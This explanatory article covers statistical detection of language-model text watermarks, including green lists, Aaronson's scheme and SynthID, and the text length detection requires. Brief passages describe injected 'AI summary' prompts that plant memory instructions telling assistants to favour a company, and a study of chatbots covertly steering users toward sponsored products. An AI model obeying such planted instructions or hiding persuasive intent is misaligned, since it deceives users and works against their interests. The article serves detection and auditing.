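# Detecting watermarks in short text, and why searching for an unknown intervention is harder

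## Three detection questions and the statistics they share

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices that readers don't notice. The company that runs the model creates the pattern using a secret number, called the key, and anyone who has the key can recompute the pattern and check whether a passage follows it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use watermarks or have announced them, largely to satisfy regulators, according to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*.

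An intervention is a deliberate change to how a model produces its output, such as a watermark or a hidden instruction to recommend a certain brand. Someone who suspects an intervention but has no key and doesn't know what the change looks like faces a much harder statistical problem than someone who has the key. Both start with a text and a suspicion that its words did not come about by ordinary chance.

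### Open and forced choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, "Hello, world!" is four tokens (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*). As a rule of thumb, 200 tokens make about 150 English words (The Indian Express, *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens. At every position in the text, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities together are the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

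The distribution depends on everything before the gap, including the system prompt, the user's request, and the words written so far. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that users normally do not see.

In the sentence "The weather in Hong Kong today was cold and grey", the word "Kong" is almost certain once "Hong" has appeared. After "cold and", the model might as easily have continued with "overcast", and few readers would care which word it used. The example of "grey" and "overcast" comes from *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explainer by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Entropy measures this difference in uncertainty, in bits. For a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely options give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. If "Kong" has a probability of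 0.99 and one other word has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

A random number normally settles the open choices. The operator can replace it with a number computed from the key and the few preceding words. The text looks as random as before, but the key holder can reconstruct the numbers used. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can work out afterwards where they came from. "Kong" provides no such evidence, because practically any number leads to the same token.

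How much evidence a passage can hold therefore depends on its length and its entropy. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) single out these two factors for the watermark in Google's Gemini models, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves a watermark less to work with. When the next token is completely predictable, the text holds no evidence. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", which a person and a machine will both complete in the same way, so no test can tell the two results apart. Proofreading comes close to this case, because if a model corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, any pattern has to be in those few corrections.

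### What the tester knows

People use "detection" for at least three different questions. They differ in what the tester knows about the pattern, its location in the text, and the baseline, which is what the output would look like without the intervention.

In keyed detection, the tester wants to know whether a text carries the mark made with their key. The tester knows the exact pattern to look for, since the key and the preceding tokens fix it at each position. They can look at every position, though those where the next token was forced will contribute little. For a baseline, they do not need to know what the model would otherwise have written, because in text produced without the key, the tokens are independent of the key's numbers. This helps because the tester seldom has the prompt behind a suspicious passage, and without it even full access to the model would not recover the next-token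 probabilities. Li and colleagues use this independence to construct scores whose distribution in unmarked text is the same whatever those probabilities were. For Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, this requirement makes keyed detection a different statistical problem from recognising machine-written text in general.

Repetition can undermine the guarantee. If the key happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty favourable scores from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated sequence once. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) cautions that this alone may not make the test valid, because some word sequences are more common than others in ordinary language.

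Commercial detectors such as Pangram and Turnitin work without a key. Their makers train models on human and machine text to classify passages by style. The error rates of these detectors come from trials on limited collections of text, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) observe in *SoK*. The false alarm rate of a sound keyed test, by contrast, follows from the random choice of the key.

A presence test checks whether a model carries a watermark of a known type when the tester lacks the key, usually by sending the model many prompts. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents such tests for three families of watermark. One family raises the probability of certain tokens depending on the last few tokens before them. The tester doesn't know which tokens get the boost, but knows that the boost should change when those last few tokens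 change and stay the same when only earlier text changes. So the researchers asked models to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. They put a repeated digit just before the gap, then varied the digit and the opening of the sentence separately.

Here the tester knows the shape of the pattern but not its content, and writes the prompt to set where it would appear. The baseline comes from the model's behaviour under other prompts. An unmarked model may well have a favourite fruit, but that preference should not change with the digit. Because the three tests target particular fingerprints, a mark from another family could pass all of them undetected.

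*Has anyone changed this output in any way at all?* This is a blind search, and the possible interventions are very different from one another. One is an undisclosed preference for a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly designating a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a chatbot under orders to promote those titles, 61.2% of participants picked one, against 22.4% with a search engine that merely ranked them higher. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. (Each of them took part in one shopping session and had nothing to compare it with, so the last figure measures human suspicion and says little about what a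 statistical test could find.)

A hidden instruction can also come from outside the company that runs the model. Microsoft (2026) found over 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind web buttons that offer an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button sends the assistant a prompt meant to plant a lasting instruction in its memory, for instance to recommend the company first. An operator can also change the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, so that the text leans towards a topic or an opinion without an instruction in any prompt. The operator can also use the open choices to carry a covert message, such as the version of the model or the identity of the user. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an ordinary extension of watermarking, in which the entropy of the text limits the length of the message.

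A tester who wants to cover all of these knows nothing definite about the pattern. It could show up in brand names, in the order of the arguments, or in the choice between "grey" and "overcast". The tester also doesn't know which prompts will reveal it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a system prompt with a mild hint of sponsorship, and the models recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens, the rate dropped to 1.0%, so an auditor who always asked for a table would have found almost nothing.

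The missing baseline may be the worst of the three gaps. Salvi and colleagues could compare their 61.2% with a chance level of 20% because they had picked the sponsored fifth at random themselves. An outsider who finds that a chatbot recommends one brand in 40% of conversations has no such figure for comparison, and the chatbot may recommend the brand simply because it is good.

### A coin and its patterns

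The three questions share a vocabulary, and a coin is enough to introduce it. Suppose someone suspects a coin of favouring heads and tosses it 100 times. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no intervention, which here means a fair coin. Under the null hypothesis the expected number of heads is 50, with a standard deviation of √100 / 2 = 5. Say the coin shows 60 heads. The z-score is the distance from the expected value in standard deviations, so z = (60 − 50) / 5 = 2. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as this one. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in about 2.8% of such series. (This is not the probability that the coin is fair, a common misreading.)

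To turn this into a test, the tester fixes in advance a threshold for raising an alarm. The false positive rate is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and power is the probability of an alarm when there is an intervention of a stated size. An alarm at 59 or more heads in 100 tosses has a false positive rate of about 4.4%, and its power against a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is about 62%. For an accusation of cheating, one false alarm in 23 tests of a fair coin is far too many. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as an example threshold, which gives roughly one false alarm in 30,000. For the coin, that means at least 71 heads in 100 tosses, and the power against the same biased coin falls to between 1 and 2%. Increasing the number of tosses to 1,000 at the same z threshold raises the power to about 99%.

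The same arithmetic applies to text. In one 36-token passage from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the key had designated a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each position. About 9 tokens would be green by chance, but 28 were. They report a z-score of 7.4 and a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. That p-value relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for such an extreme result in so short a text. The exact binomial probability of 28 or more green tokens is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, several hundred times larger but still negligible. The evidence weakens quickly when there are fewer open choices. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a paragraph in which eight words could have been different and seven of them match the key. If each word has an even chance of matching, at least seven of the eight will match by luck 3.5% of the time.

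So far we have suspected the coin of one specific bias, towards heads. If it could deviate from fairness in any pattern, a test's power would depend on which pattern the coin follows. A coin that strictly alternates heads and tails is not fair, yet it produces exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses and a z-score of zero, so the test for extra heads has no power against it. A test for alternation would quickly detect that coin but would probably miss one that favours heads on every seventh toss.

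A match between coin tosses and a pattern is stronger evidence if the tester chose the pattern before tossing the coin. Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, all equally likely for a fair coin. Whatever comes up, exactly one list of heads and tails matches all twenty. If somebody had written that list down beforehand, the match would have a p-value of about one in a million. Writing it down afterwards provides no evidence, because a fair coin always produces tosses that match some list, so the procedure "find a list that fits" has a false positive rate of 100%. The same is true of words, since any finite sequence perfectly obeys some rule. Searching a limited set of patterns falls between these two cases, and how much the search weakens the evidence depends on how many patterns the tester tries (the theory of blind search takes this up). A tester can still use a pattern that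 someone noticed in old tosses by fixing it and then tossing the coin again.

A watermark key is in effect a list written before the coin is tossed. Li and colleagues show this with a toy model that has only two tokens, 0 and 1. At each step the key supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the model writes 0 if that number is at most the probability of token 0, and 1 otherwise. Averaged over keys, both tokens appear exactly as often as they would without the watermark, so counting the ones doesn't reveal it. But the ones fall where the secret numbers are high. When both tokens are equally likely at every step, the text looks like a run of fair coin tosses to anyone without the key, but the correlation between tokens and numbers has an expected z-score of about 0.87√n after n tokens, or 4.3 after 25.

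Zhao and colleagues build this order of events into their definition of the false positive rate. They hold any given text fixed, draw the key at random, and ask how often the detector flags the text, so the definition assumes nothing about how people write. Such a test can reject only a narrow null hypothesis. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* words it as "not watermarked with this specific scheme". A text that the detector does not flag may still carry another company's watermark or a paid recommendation.

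## How a watermark is planted and scored with the key

Dathathri and colleagues split a keyed watermark into three parts: a generator that computes a number from the key at each position, a sampling rule that uses the number to choose the next token, and a score that measures how closely a text fits the numbers. The three schemes below can all use the same generator, but they choose tokens differently and their detectors add up different quantities.

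The generator is a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. The input is the key and the last few tokens, which are called the context window. A detector recovers the numbers by sliding this window along the passage.

Dathathri and colleagues use a window of four tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three as a compromise for the basic version of their scheme. With a one-token window, someone without the key could work out part of the pattern by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which. With a five-token window, changing one word replaces the numbers at the next five positions, so light editing damages the watermark more.

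### Green lists

The last layer of a language model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax formula pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σ exp(lᵢ) turns the logits into probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues change the logits just before that step. The software hashes the key and the context window, then uses the hash to randomly split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax formula and draws the next token as usual. Adding δ multiplies exp(lₖ) by e^δ for each green token before the formula rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

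For example, a model might write "The sea was calm and the sky turned grey", with each word counted as one token, a window of one token, γ = ½ and δ = 2. After "was", the model gives "calm" a probability of 40%, "flat" 30%, "rough" 20% and "loud" 10%, and the key puts "calm" and "loud" on the green list. The watermark multiplies their weights by e² ≈ 7.4. After rescaling, "calm" has 70%, "loud" 18%, "flat" 7% and "rough" 5%. The chance of a green word has risen from 50% to 88%, and the model draws "calm".

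Suppose "the" is red and has a 98% probability of following "and". If half of the remaining 2% is green, the watermark lowers the probability of "the" only to 92%, so the model will still very likely write it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose this soft rule over a simpler one that forbids red tokens, because a ban could stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

To score the sentence, the detector recomputes the green list at each position and looks up the colour of the token that is there. It skips the opening "The", which has no token before it. Say the key gives these colours:

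| Preceding token | The | sea | was | calm | and | the | sky | turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored token | sea | was | calm | and | the | sky | turned | grey |
| Colour | green | red | green | green | red | green | green | green |

With G green tokens among n scored ones, the score is z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)). Here G = 6 and n = 8, so z = (6 − 4) / √2 = 1.41. A person who has never seen the key would get six or more green tokens out of eight with 37 keys in 256, or 14.5%, which is no evidence worth mentioning. (The bell-curve approximation gives 7.9%, a reminder not to trust it on so few tokens.)

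If the green list had held only a quarter of the vocabulary, the same six green tokens would give z = 3.27 and an exact p-value of 0.4%, because fewer tokens would be green by chance. But the model would also have fewer green words to choose from, so six out of eight would be harder to reach.

### The largest r^(1/p)

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme that leaves the logits unchanged and replaces the random draw. He developed it while on leave at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype. In the simplest case, the model gives several tokens equal probability. The software then uses the key and the context to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each of these tokens, and chooses the token with the largest r.

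When the probabilities differ, the more likely tokens need an advantage. The Blopig blog post *Claude now watermarks its text* (2026) gives the general rule, in which the model raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and writes the token with the largest result.

Suppose that, for the four words that could follow "was" in the earlier example, r is 0.55 for "calm", 0.90 for "flat", 0.80 for "rough" and 0.70 for "loud". Then r^(1/p) is 0.22, 0.70, 0.33 and 0.03, and the software writes "flat" because it has the highest value. Because "loud" has a probability of only 10%, it would have needed an r of about 0.97 to be chosen.

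This rule picks each token with exactly its original probability, averaged over keys. The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among independent events of this kind, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The rates here are the token probabilities, which add to 1, so each token comes first with probability p.

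Li and colleagues consider rules that rate each token by its own p and r, write the highest-rated token, and still work if two tokens are merged into one. They prove that any such rule that preserves the probabilities must rank the tokens in the same order as r^(1/p), so there is essentially no alternative of this type. Researchers often call the scheme Gumbel-max, after the sampling method behind it, and Aaronson calls it the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

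Aaronson's detection score adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens. A token with r = 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with r = 0.9 contributes 2.30. In text written without the key, r is uniform and the average contribution is exactly 1. In marked text, the average depends on how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. It is 1.5 if the model had two equally likely tokens, 2.08 if it had four, and 1 if the next token was certain.

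The total score over n tokens of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution with parameters n and 1. *Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) points out that this holds exactly at any length, whereas the z-score for green lists relies on a bell-curve approximation. For eight watermarked tokens, each chosen from four equally likely options, the expected total is 16.7. Unmarked text of the same length averages 8 and reaches 16.7 about 0.7% of the time.

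### A tournament between candidates

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed for Google, also leaves the logits unchanged. The software uses the key and the context window to derive m functions, g₁ to gₘ, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. It then draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's next-token distribution, possibly with repeats. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher g₁ value from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them by g₂, and so on until one token is left.

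For example, with m = 2, suppose the software draws four candidates to follow "was": "calm", "flat", "calm" and "rough". In the first round, g₁ is 0 for "calm" and 1 for "flat" and "rough", so "flat" and "rough" each beat one "calm". In the final, g₂ is 1 for "rough" and 0 for "flat", so the model writes "rough".

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would mean drawing 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion. A program can get the same result without drawing them by updating the token probabilities round by round. If q is the total probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1 in a given round, a token with probability p and g-value g has probability p(1 + g − q) after that round, so tokens with g = 1 become more likely and the rest less likely. With 30 rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model's time per token rose from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

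The score is the mean of all m g-values over all n tokens. In unmarked text each g-value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the score has an expected value of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√(mn)), as Blopig explains. For eight tokens and 30 rounds, this standard deviation is 0.032. Marked text has a higher expected score because tokens with g = 1 beat tokens with g = 0. When the two tokens in a match are different, at least one has g = 1 three times out of four, but when they are the same, the winner's g-value is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

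The first-round value therefore averages ½ plus a quarter of the probability that two random draws from the model differ, which comes to 0.69 for four equally likely tokens. Later rounds add less because each round uses up some of the entropy and leaves the surviving candidates more alike. A detector can account for this by giving the early rounds more weight.

### Why the detector needs no model of human writing

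Now suppose a person wrote the sentence about the sea without the key. Whether "calm" is green after "was" depends only on the key, and half of all keys make it green. The same is true of "grey" after "turned" and of any other pair of tokens. Across keys, the number of green tokens among the eight follows a binomial distribution. The same distribution applies to eight tokens from any other text, as long as no pair repeats, because the randomness comes from the key.

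Li and colleagues use the term "pivot" for a score that has this property and is computed from a token and the key's number at its position. The token's colour, Aaronson's r and the g-values are all pivots, each with its own known curve. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) note that r is uniform and that SynthID's score, in a variant where the g-values range from 0 to 1, is distributed like an average of uniform numbers. The detector can use the known curve to set a threshold for any false positive rate without samples of human writing.

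The argument rests on two assumptions, which Li and colleagues state. The first is that the hash function's output behaves like fresh, independent random numbers at every position. Cryptographers have well-tested functions for this. The second is that a writer who doesn't know the key, such as a person or another company's model, chooses words independently of those numbers.

A pivot can be computed without the next-token probabilities, which the detector doesn't have, but it gives up some information. With those probabilities, the detector could calculate how likely the text was with and without the watermark, and the ratio of the two would make the most powerful test. To be useful, a pivot must also have a different distribution in marked text than in unmarked text. The key's number on its own, without the token, has a known distribution, but it is the same in both.

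A detector can therefore ignore parts of a text, such as all numerals or all tokens that look predictable. Hong and colleagues show that the test remains valid if the rule for skipping tokens depends only on the visible text and not on the hidden colours. Dropping red tokens because they are red would produce a false alarm on almost any text.

The known curve describes scores across all possible keys, but a company may use one key for millions of texts. If that key makes "the" green after "of", common phrases will push the false positive rate somewhat above what the formula predicts, while another key's rate may be lower. To address this, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tests 50 keys on unmarked text, chooses the one whose p-values come closest to the predicted distribution, and checks the result on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

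### Repeated phrases

Repeated phrases such as "Barack Obama" break the assumption that each score uses a fresh number, because each repeat reuses the same one. *ByteMark* (2026), which watermarks bytes instead of tokens, derives the effect on the score. If a detector treats all scores as independent, the variance of its z-score in unmarked text is ΣAᵢ²/N, where Aᵢ is the number of times the i-th combination of context and token occurs and N is the total number of scored tokens. The variance is 1 if no combination repeats and greater than 1 otherwise.

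Suppose a human-written article has 300 scored tokens, "Obama" follows "Barack" thirty times, and the other 270 pairs are all different. The variance of z across keys is then (30² + 270)/300 = 3.9. Half of all keys make "Obama" green after "Barack", and with those keys the thirty repeats alone add 15 more green tokens than expected. An alarm threshold of z > 4 should give one false alarm in about 30,000 keys, but for this article it gives one in about 230.

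Repetition in real texts can mislead the test much more. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a p-value of 10⁻²¹ for 256 tokens of unmarked text, using a green-list test with γ = ¼ and a two-token window. The passage is about a genus of thrips, a kind of insect, whose Latin names break into the same few tokens again and again. Bullet lists cause the same problem because each item begins with the same line break and symbol.

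*Three Bricks* tries two ways to score repeated material only once. The first scores a token only if its context window has not occurred earlier in the text, and the second scores a token only if that window and token have not occurred together before. The second scores more of the text, because different tokens after the same window have different numbers.

When green lists have a fixed size, those numbers are not quite independent, because each token on the list leaves slightly less room for the others. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids this by colouring each token separately, so an exact binomial test can replace the z-score. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) does the same in the extreme case of a single green list for the whole text, where a word has the same colour each time it appears. Its detector counts each distinct word once, and its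 false positive rate in experiments matched the theory.

*ByteMark* finds that counting repeats brings no benefit if every distinct combination carries the same average signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues even expect discarding repeats to improve detection, since repeated phrases are usually predictable and hold little of the watermark.

Scoring repeats only once fixes the test, but repetition also affects the writing. Suppose the same context window occurs twice in an answer, and both times the model would write "big" or "large" with equal probability. Without a watermark, each of the four possible pairs of words has a 25% chance. Under Aaronson's rule, the same window gives the same numbers, so the model writes the same word both times. Each word still has a 50% chance of appearing at either place, but the two mixed pairs never occur. In bad cases, the text can get stuck in a loop.

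To prevent this, SynthID-Text uses repeated-context masking. It records the windows it has already used, and when one recurs, it draws the next token with ordinary random numbers. The second choice between "big" and "large" is then independent of the first, so all four pairs are possible again. The detector also skips repeated windows, because the tokens drawn there carry no watermark.

The operator chooses how far back the record goes. Dathathri and colleagues mostly clear it after every response, but it can also cover the last K responses or all of them. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes another choice, which is whether windows in the prompt count as used. In the published reference code they don't, because the record is empty when the model begins its answer. A one-line change would include them. With that change, if the model copied a phrase from the prompt,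 the token after the copied window would carry no mark.

### Shifted and preserved distributions

A distribution-preserving watermark leaves the probability of every text unchanged when averaged over keys. Papers define this property at different strengths, which Dathathri and colleagues put in order. The weakest version, which Li and colleagues call unbiasedness, preserves only the probability of each single token given the text before it. A stronger version preserves the probability of every complete response, and still stronger ones preserve the joint probability of several responses. The example with "big" and "large" meets the weakest version but not the next. All versions preserve the probabilities as they stand after the operator has applied settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens.

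A choice between two tokens is enough to see which schemes preserve the single-token probabilities. Let one token have a probability of 90% and its rival 10%, and let a separate coin toss decide for each token whether the key favours it. Half of the time the key treats both alike and nothing changes. The other cases look like this, with one round for the tournaments:

| Scheme | Probability of the 90% token if the key favours it | If the key favours its rival | Average over all keys |
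|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 98.5% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| Tournament, two candidates per match | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Tournament, three candidates per match | 99.9% | 72.9% | 88.2% |

The green list shifts the average distribution because a likely token loses far more probability when δ is added to its rival than it gains when δ is added to the token itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that the shift disappears when one token is certain and when all tokens are equally likely, so it distorts only the choices in between. A later variant, DiPMark, also uses coloured lists but leaves the average distribution unchanged.

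With two candidates per match, a token's gains under favourable keys offset its losses under unfavourable ones, so its average probability stays at 90%. This follows from the formula p(1 + g − q), since g and q both average ½. Matches between three or more candidates don't preserve the average. Dathathri and colleagues offer them as an option for operators who want a stronger mark and accept some loss of quality. Aaronson's rule is absent from the table because, once the key is fixed, the token's probability is either 100% or 0%. It is 100% for nine keys in ten.

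Preserving whole responses requires masking as well as a suitable sampling rule, and the record of used windows must go back as far as the guarantee applies. A longer record takes more computing time and leaves more positions unmarked. The detector usually has only the passage itself, so it cannot identify windows that earlier responses had already used, and it scores some unmarked tokens as if they could carry the mark.

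Every scheme changes the distribution for any one key. If the same prompt is sent a hundred times and the software applies Aaronson's rule with the same key each time, the answers will be identical. Tournaments leave some room for chance, but they also reduce the variety between answers. The version that Google tried on live Gemini traffic and then adopted protects each single response but accepts this loss of variety. An outsider might be able to notice the loss from many responses, and ruling that out requires the stricter, cryptographic kind of undetectability.

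## Theory: how many words are enough when the key is known

How much text a keyed test needs depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing words and on how reliable the verdict has to be. The lengths below are all for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a power of 90%. They also assume that the tester knows where the marked passage begins and ends, and that nobody has edited it.

### A length formula for green lists

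Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list and p the share of green tokens in marked text. In n scored tokens of unmarked text, the number of green tokens has mean γn and standard deviation √(nγ(1 − γ)). The tester sets the alarm threshold z_α standard deviations above the mean. For a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, z_α is 3.719.

In marked text, the green count averages pn, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). To catch 90% of marked passages, this average must lie z_β = 1.282 of its own standard deviations above the threshold:

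pn − z_β√(np(1 − p)) = γn + z_α√(nγ(1 − γ))

Dividing by √n and solving for n gives the required length:

n = [(z_α√(γ(1 − γ)) + z_β√(p(1 − p))) / (p − γ)]²

The formula relies on the bell curve. For γ = ½, the exact binomial distribution gives nearly the same answers:

| Green share in marked text | Tokens by the formula | Tokens by the exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 31 |
| 75% | 94 | 95 |
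| 60% | 619 | 622 |

(The exact power moves in small steps, because the threshold has to be a whole number of tokens. At 33 tokens and a green share of 90%, it dips to 89.4%.)

In English words, these passages are about 23, 70 and 470 words long. The length grows so quickly because the formula squares the gap between p and γ, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the length needed. With δ = 2, the green share cannot average more than 88%, even if the model has hundreds of equally good tokens to choose from, and it is lower when the model has fewer.

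### Why evidence adds up

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test flags text as watermarked when the likelihood ratio is high enough. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result in watermarked text divided by its probability in unwatermarked text.

If marked text is 90% green and unmarked text 50%, each green token multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each red one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The sentence about the sea had six green tokens and two red ones, so its ratio is 1.8⁶ × 0.2² = 1.36, which is hardly any evidence. But because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up over a longer text. Each token of marked text adds 0.53 bits on average, so after 25 tokens the ratio is typically around 10,000 to 1.

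The order of the colours doesn't affect this product, so only the total number of green tokens carries information, as He, Shang and colleagues note. Counting them is therefore the most powerful test on the colours if p is the same at every position.

At a fixed false positive rate, the miss rate falls exponentially with length. For γ = ½ and a green share of p, each further token eventually multiplies the miss rate by 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.60 when p is 90%, 0.87 when it is 75% and 0.98 when it is 60%. At 90%, doubling the passage from 31 to 62 tokens lowers the miss rate from 8.3% to about 0.009%. Li and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound for any test that adds up one score per token, as long as every next-token distribution has some minimum uncertainty.

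### Aaronson's score and better ones

Suppose the model has k equally likely tokens at every position. Under Aaronson's rule, it writes the token with the largest r, so that token's score, −ln(1 − r), is the largest of k independent exponential variables. The average score is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k.

With the exact distributions of the total score, the test needs 123 tokens for k = 2, 31 for k = 4 and 12 for k = 10. Approximating the distributions for marked and unmarked text with bell curves gives 107, 24 and 8, which are too low. In unmarked text the total follows a gamma distribution, which has a thicker upper tail than the bell curve, so the threshold has to be higher. For 12 tokens, the correct threshold is 29.3. The bell curve would put it at 24.9 and cause fifteen times as many false alarms as intended.

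Li and colleagues find that Aaronson's score is not the best one for his own watermark. Equally likely options show why. The r of the chosen token then has the density krᵏ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of ln r. A test on that sum needs about half as many tokens:

| Equally likely options | Entropy per token | Green list, δ = 2 | Aaronson's score | Sum of ln r | Probabilities known |
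|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 167 | 123 | 59 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 60 | 31 | 17 | 7 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 40 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The last column is for a detector that knows the next-token probabilities as well as the key. It can work out which token the key would have produced at each position and check whether the text contains exactly those tokens. An unmarked text passes this check with a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. For 14 choices between two equally likely options, this is 1 in 16,384. But a detector seldom has the next-token probabilities, and changing a single word makes a marked text fail.

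The sum of ln r is sometimes the worse score. If every position has one token with a probability of 99% and another with 1%, detection takes about 11,400 tokens with Aaronson's score and about 63,000 with the sum of ln r. Someone running a detector without the token probabilities cannot tell which score suits the passage.

Li and colleagues therefore look for the score with the best guaranteed performance over all distributions in which no token is more likely than 1 − Δ, for some chosen Δ. For each score, they work out how fast the miss rate falls as the text gets longer under the least favourable of these distributions, and they choose the score for which it falls fastest. The solution for Aaronson's watermark has a simple formula, and it outperformed the existing scores in their numerical experiments. Their theory describes long texts, so it doesn't guarantee that the same score is best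 for a passage of 20 or 30 tokens.

### Length in open choices

When the next token is certain, its score has the same distribution in marked and unmarked text, so the score leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Li and colleagues show that the guaranteed rate is zero for every score if the class of possible distributions places no limit on such forced choices.

Forced choices are common in practice. Li and colleagues recorded the probability of the most likely token at 4,997 positions in output from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo. This probability was above 99% at about 30% of the positions and above 99.9% at about 19%.

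Forced tokens also make the test worse if the detector counts them, because they add chance variation but no signal. Suppose marked text would be 90% green in its open choices, but each token has an even chance of being forced. Half of the forced tokens are green by chance, so the overall green share falls to 70%. The formula then gives 150 tokens, of which about 75 are open. A detector that could skip the forced tokens would need only about 32 open ones, in a passage of about 64 tokens. In general, if a fraction f of the tokens is open, a detector that counts every token needs about 1/f² times the length it would need if all were open, and one that skips the forced tokens needs 1/f times that length.

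As a middle course, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose weighting each token according to its entropy in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, and report better detection in low-entropy text. Another method, SWEET, plants the watermark only at high-entropy positions. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) objects that the detector in such methods needs the original model to calculate entropy, and that giving the model to third parties could leak it. A smaller model can estimate the entropy instead, but this works well only if its architecture is similar to the original's. The paper's solution is to train a small separate model for this task.

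### Are 20 words enough?

According to the Hindustan Times article, as few as 20 words are enough in theory to identify AI-generated text. The article also reports a more careful claim by John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, that with certain combinations of words, a text as short as a tweet could have a one in 10,000 chance of a false positive.

A false positive rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a test works, because a detector could achieve one in 10,000 on a two-word text by almost never flagging anything. The article doesn't report how many marked texts of this length a detector would catch, but the calculations above can supply that number.

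Twenty words are about 27 tokens. If each token is a choice among ten equally likely options, Aaronson's score detects practically every watermarked passage of this length at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. With four options it detects about 81%, and with two options about 5%. A green-list detector detects 72% if the watermarked text is 90% green, which would require a δ above 2.

Real sentences mix open and forced choices. If ten of the 27 tokens are forced and the detector cannot skip them, the other 17 must all be ten-way choices for Aaronson's score to reach 90% power. Without the forced tokens, 12 such choices would be enough.

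So the claim is correct for some passages, but only because it is limited to "certain combinations". Twenty words of a story or an advertising slogan may allow enough choice of wording, but a date, a name and an address in the same space probably don't. If the probabilities were known, the requirement would be much lower. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 13.3 bits, or about half a bit for each of the 27 tokens.

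### What no watermark can beat

These lengths are for particular watermarking schemes and detection scores. In *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ask what the best possible watermark could achieve. They treat a complete response as a single random choice among all possible texts, and they let the designer choose how the text is generated and how it is detected together.

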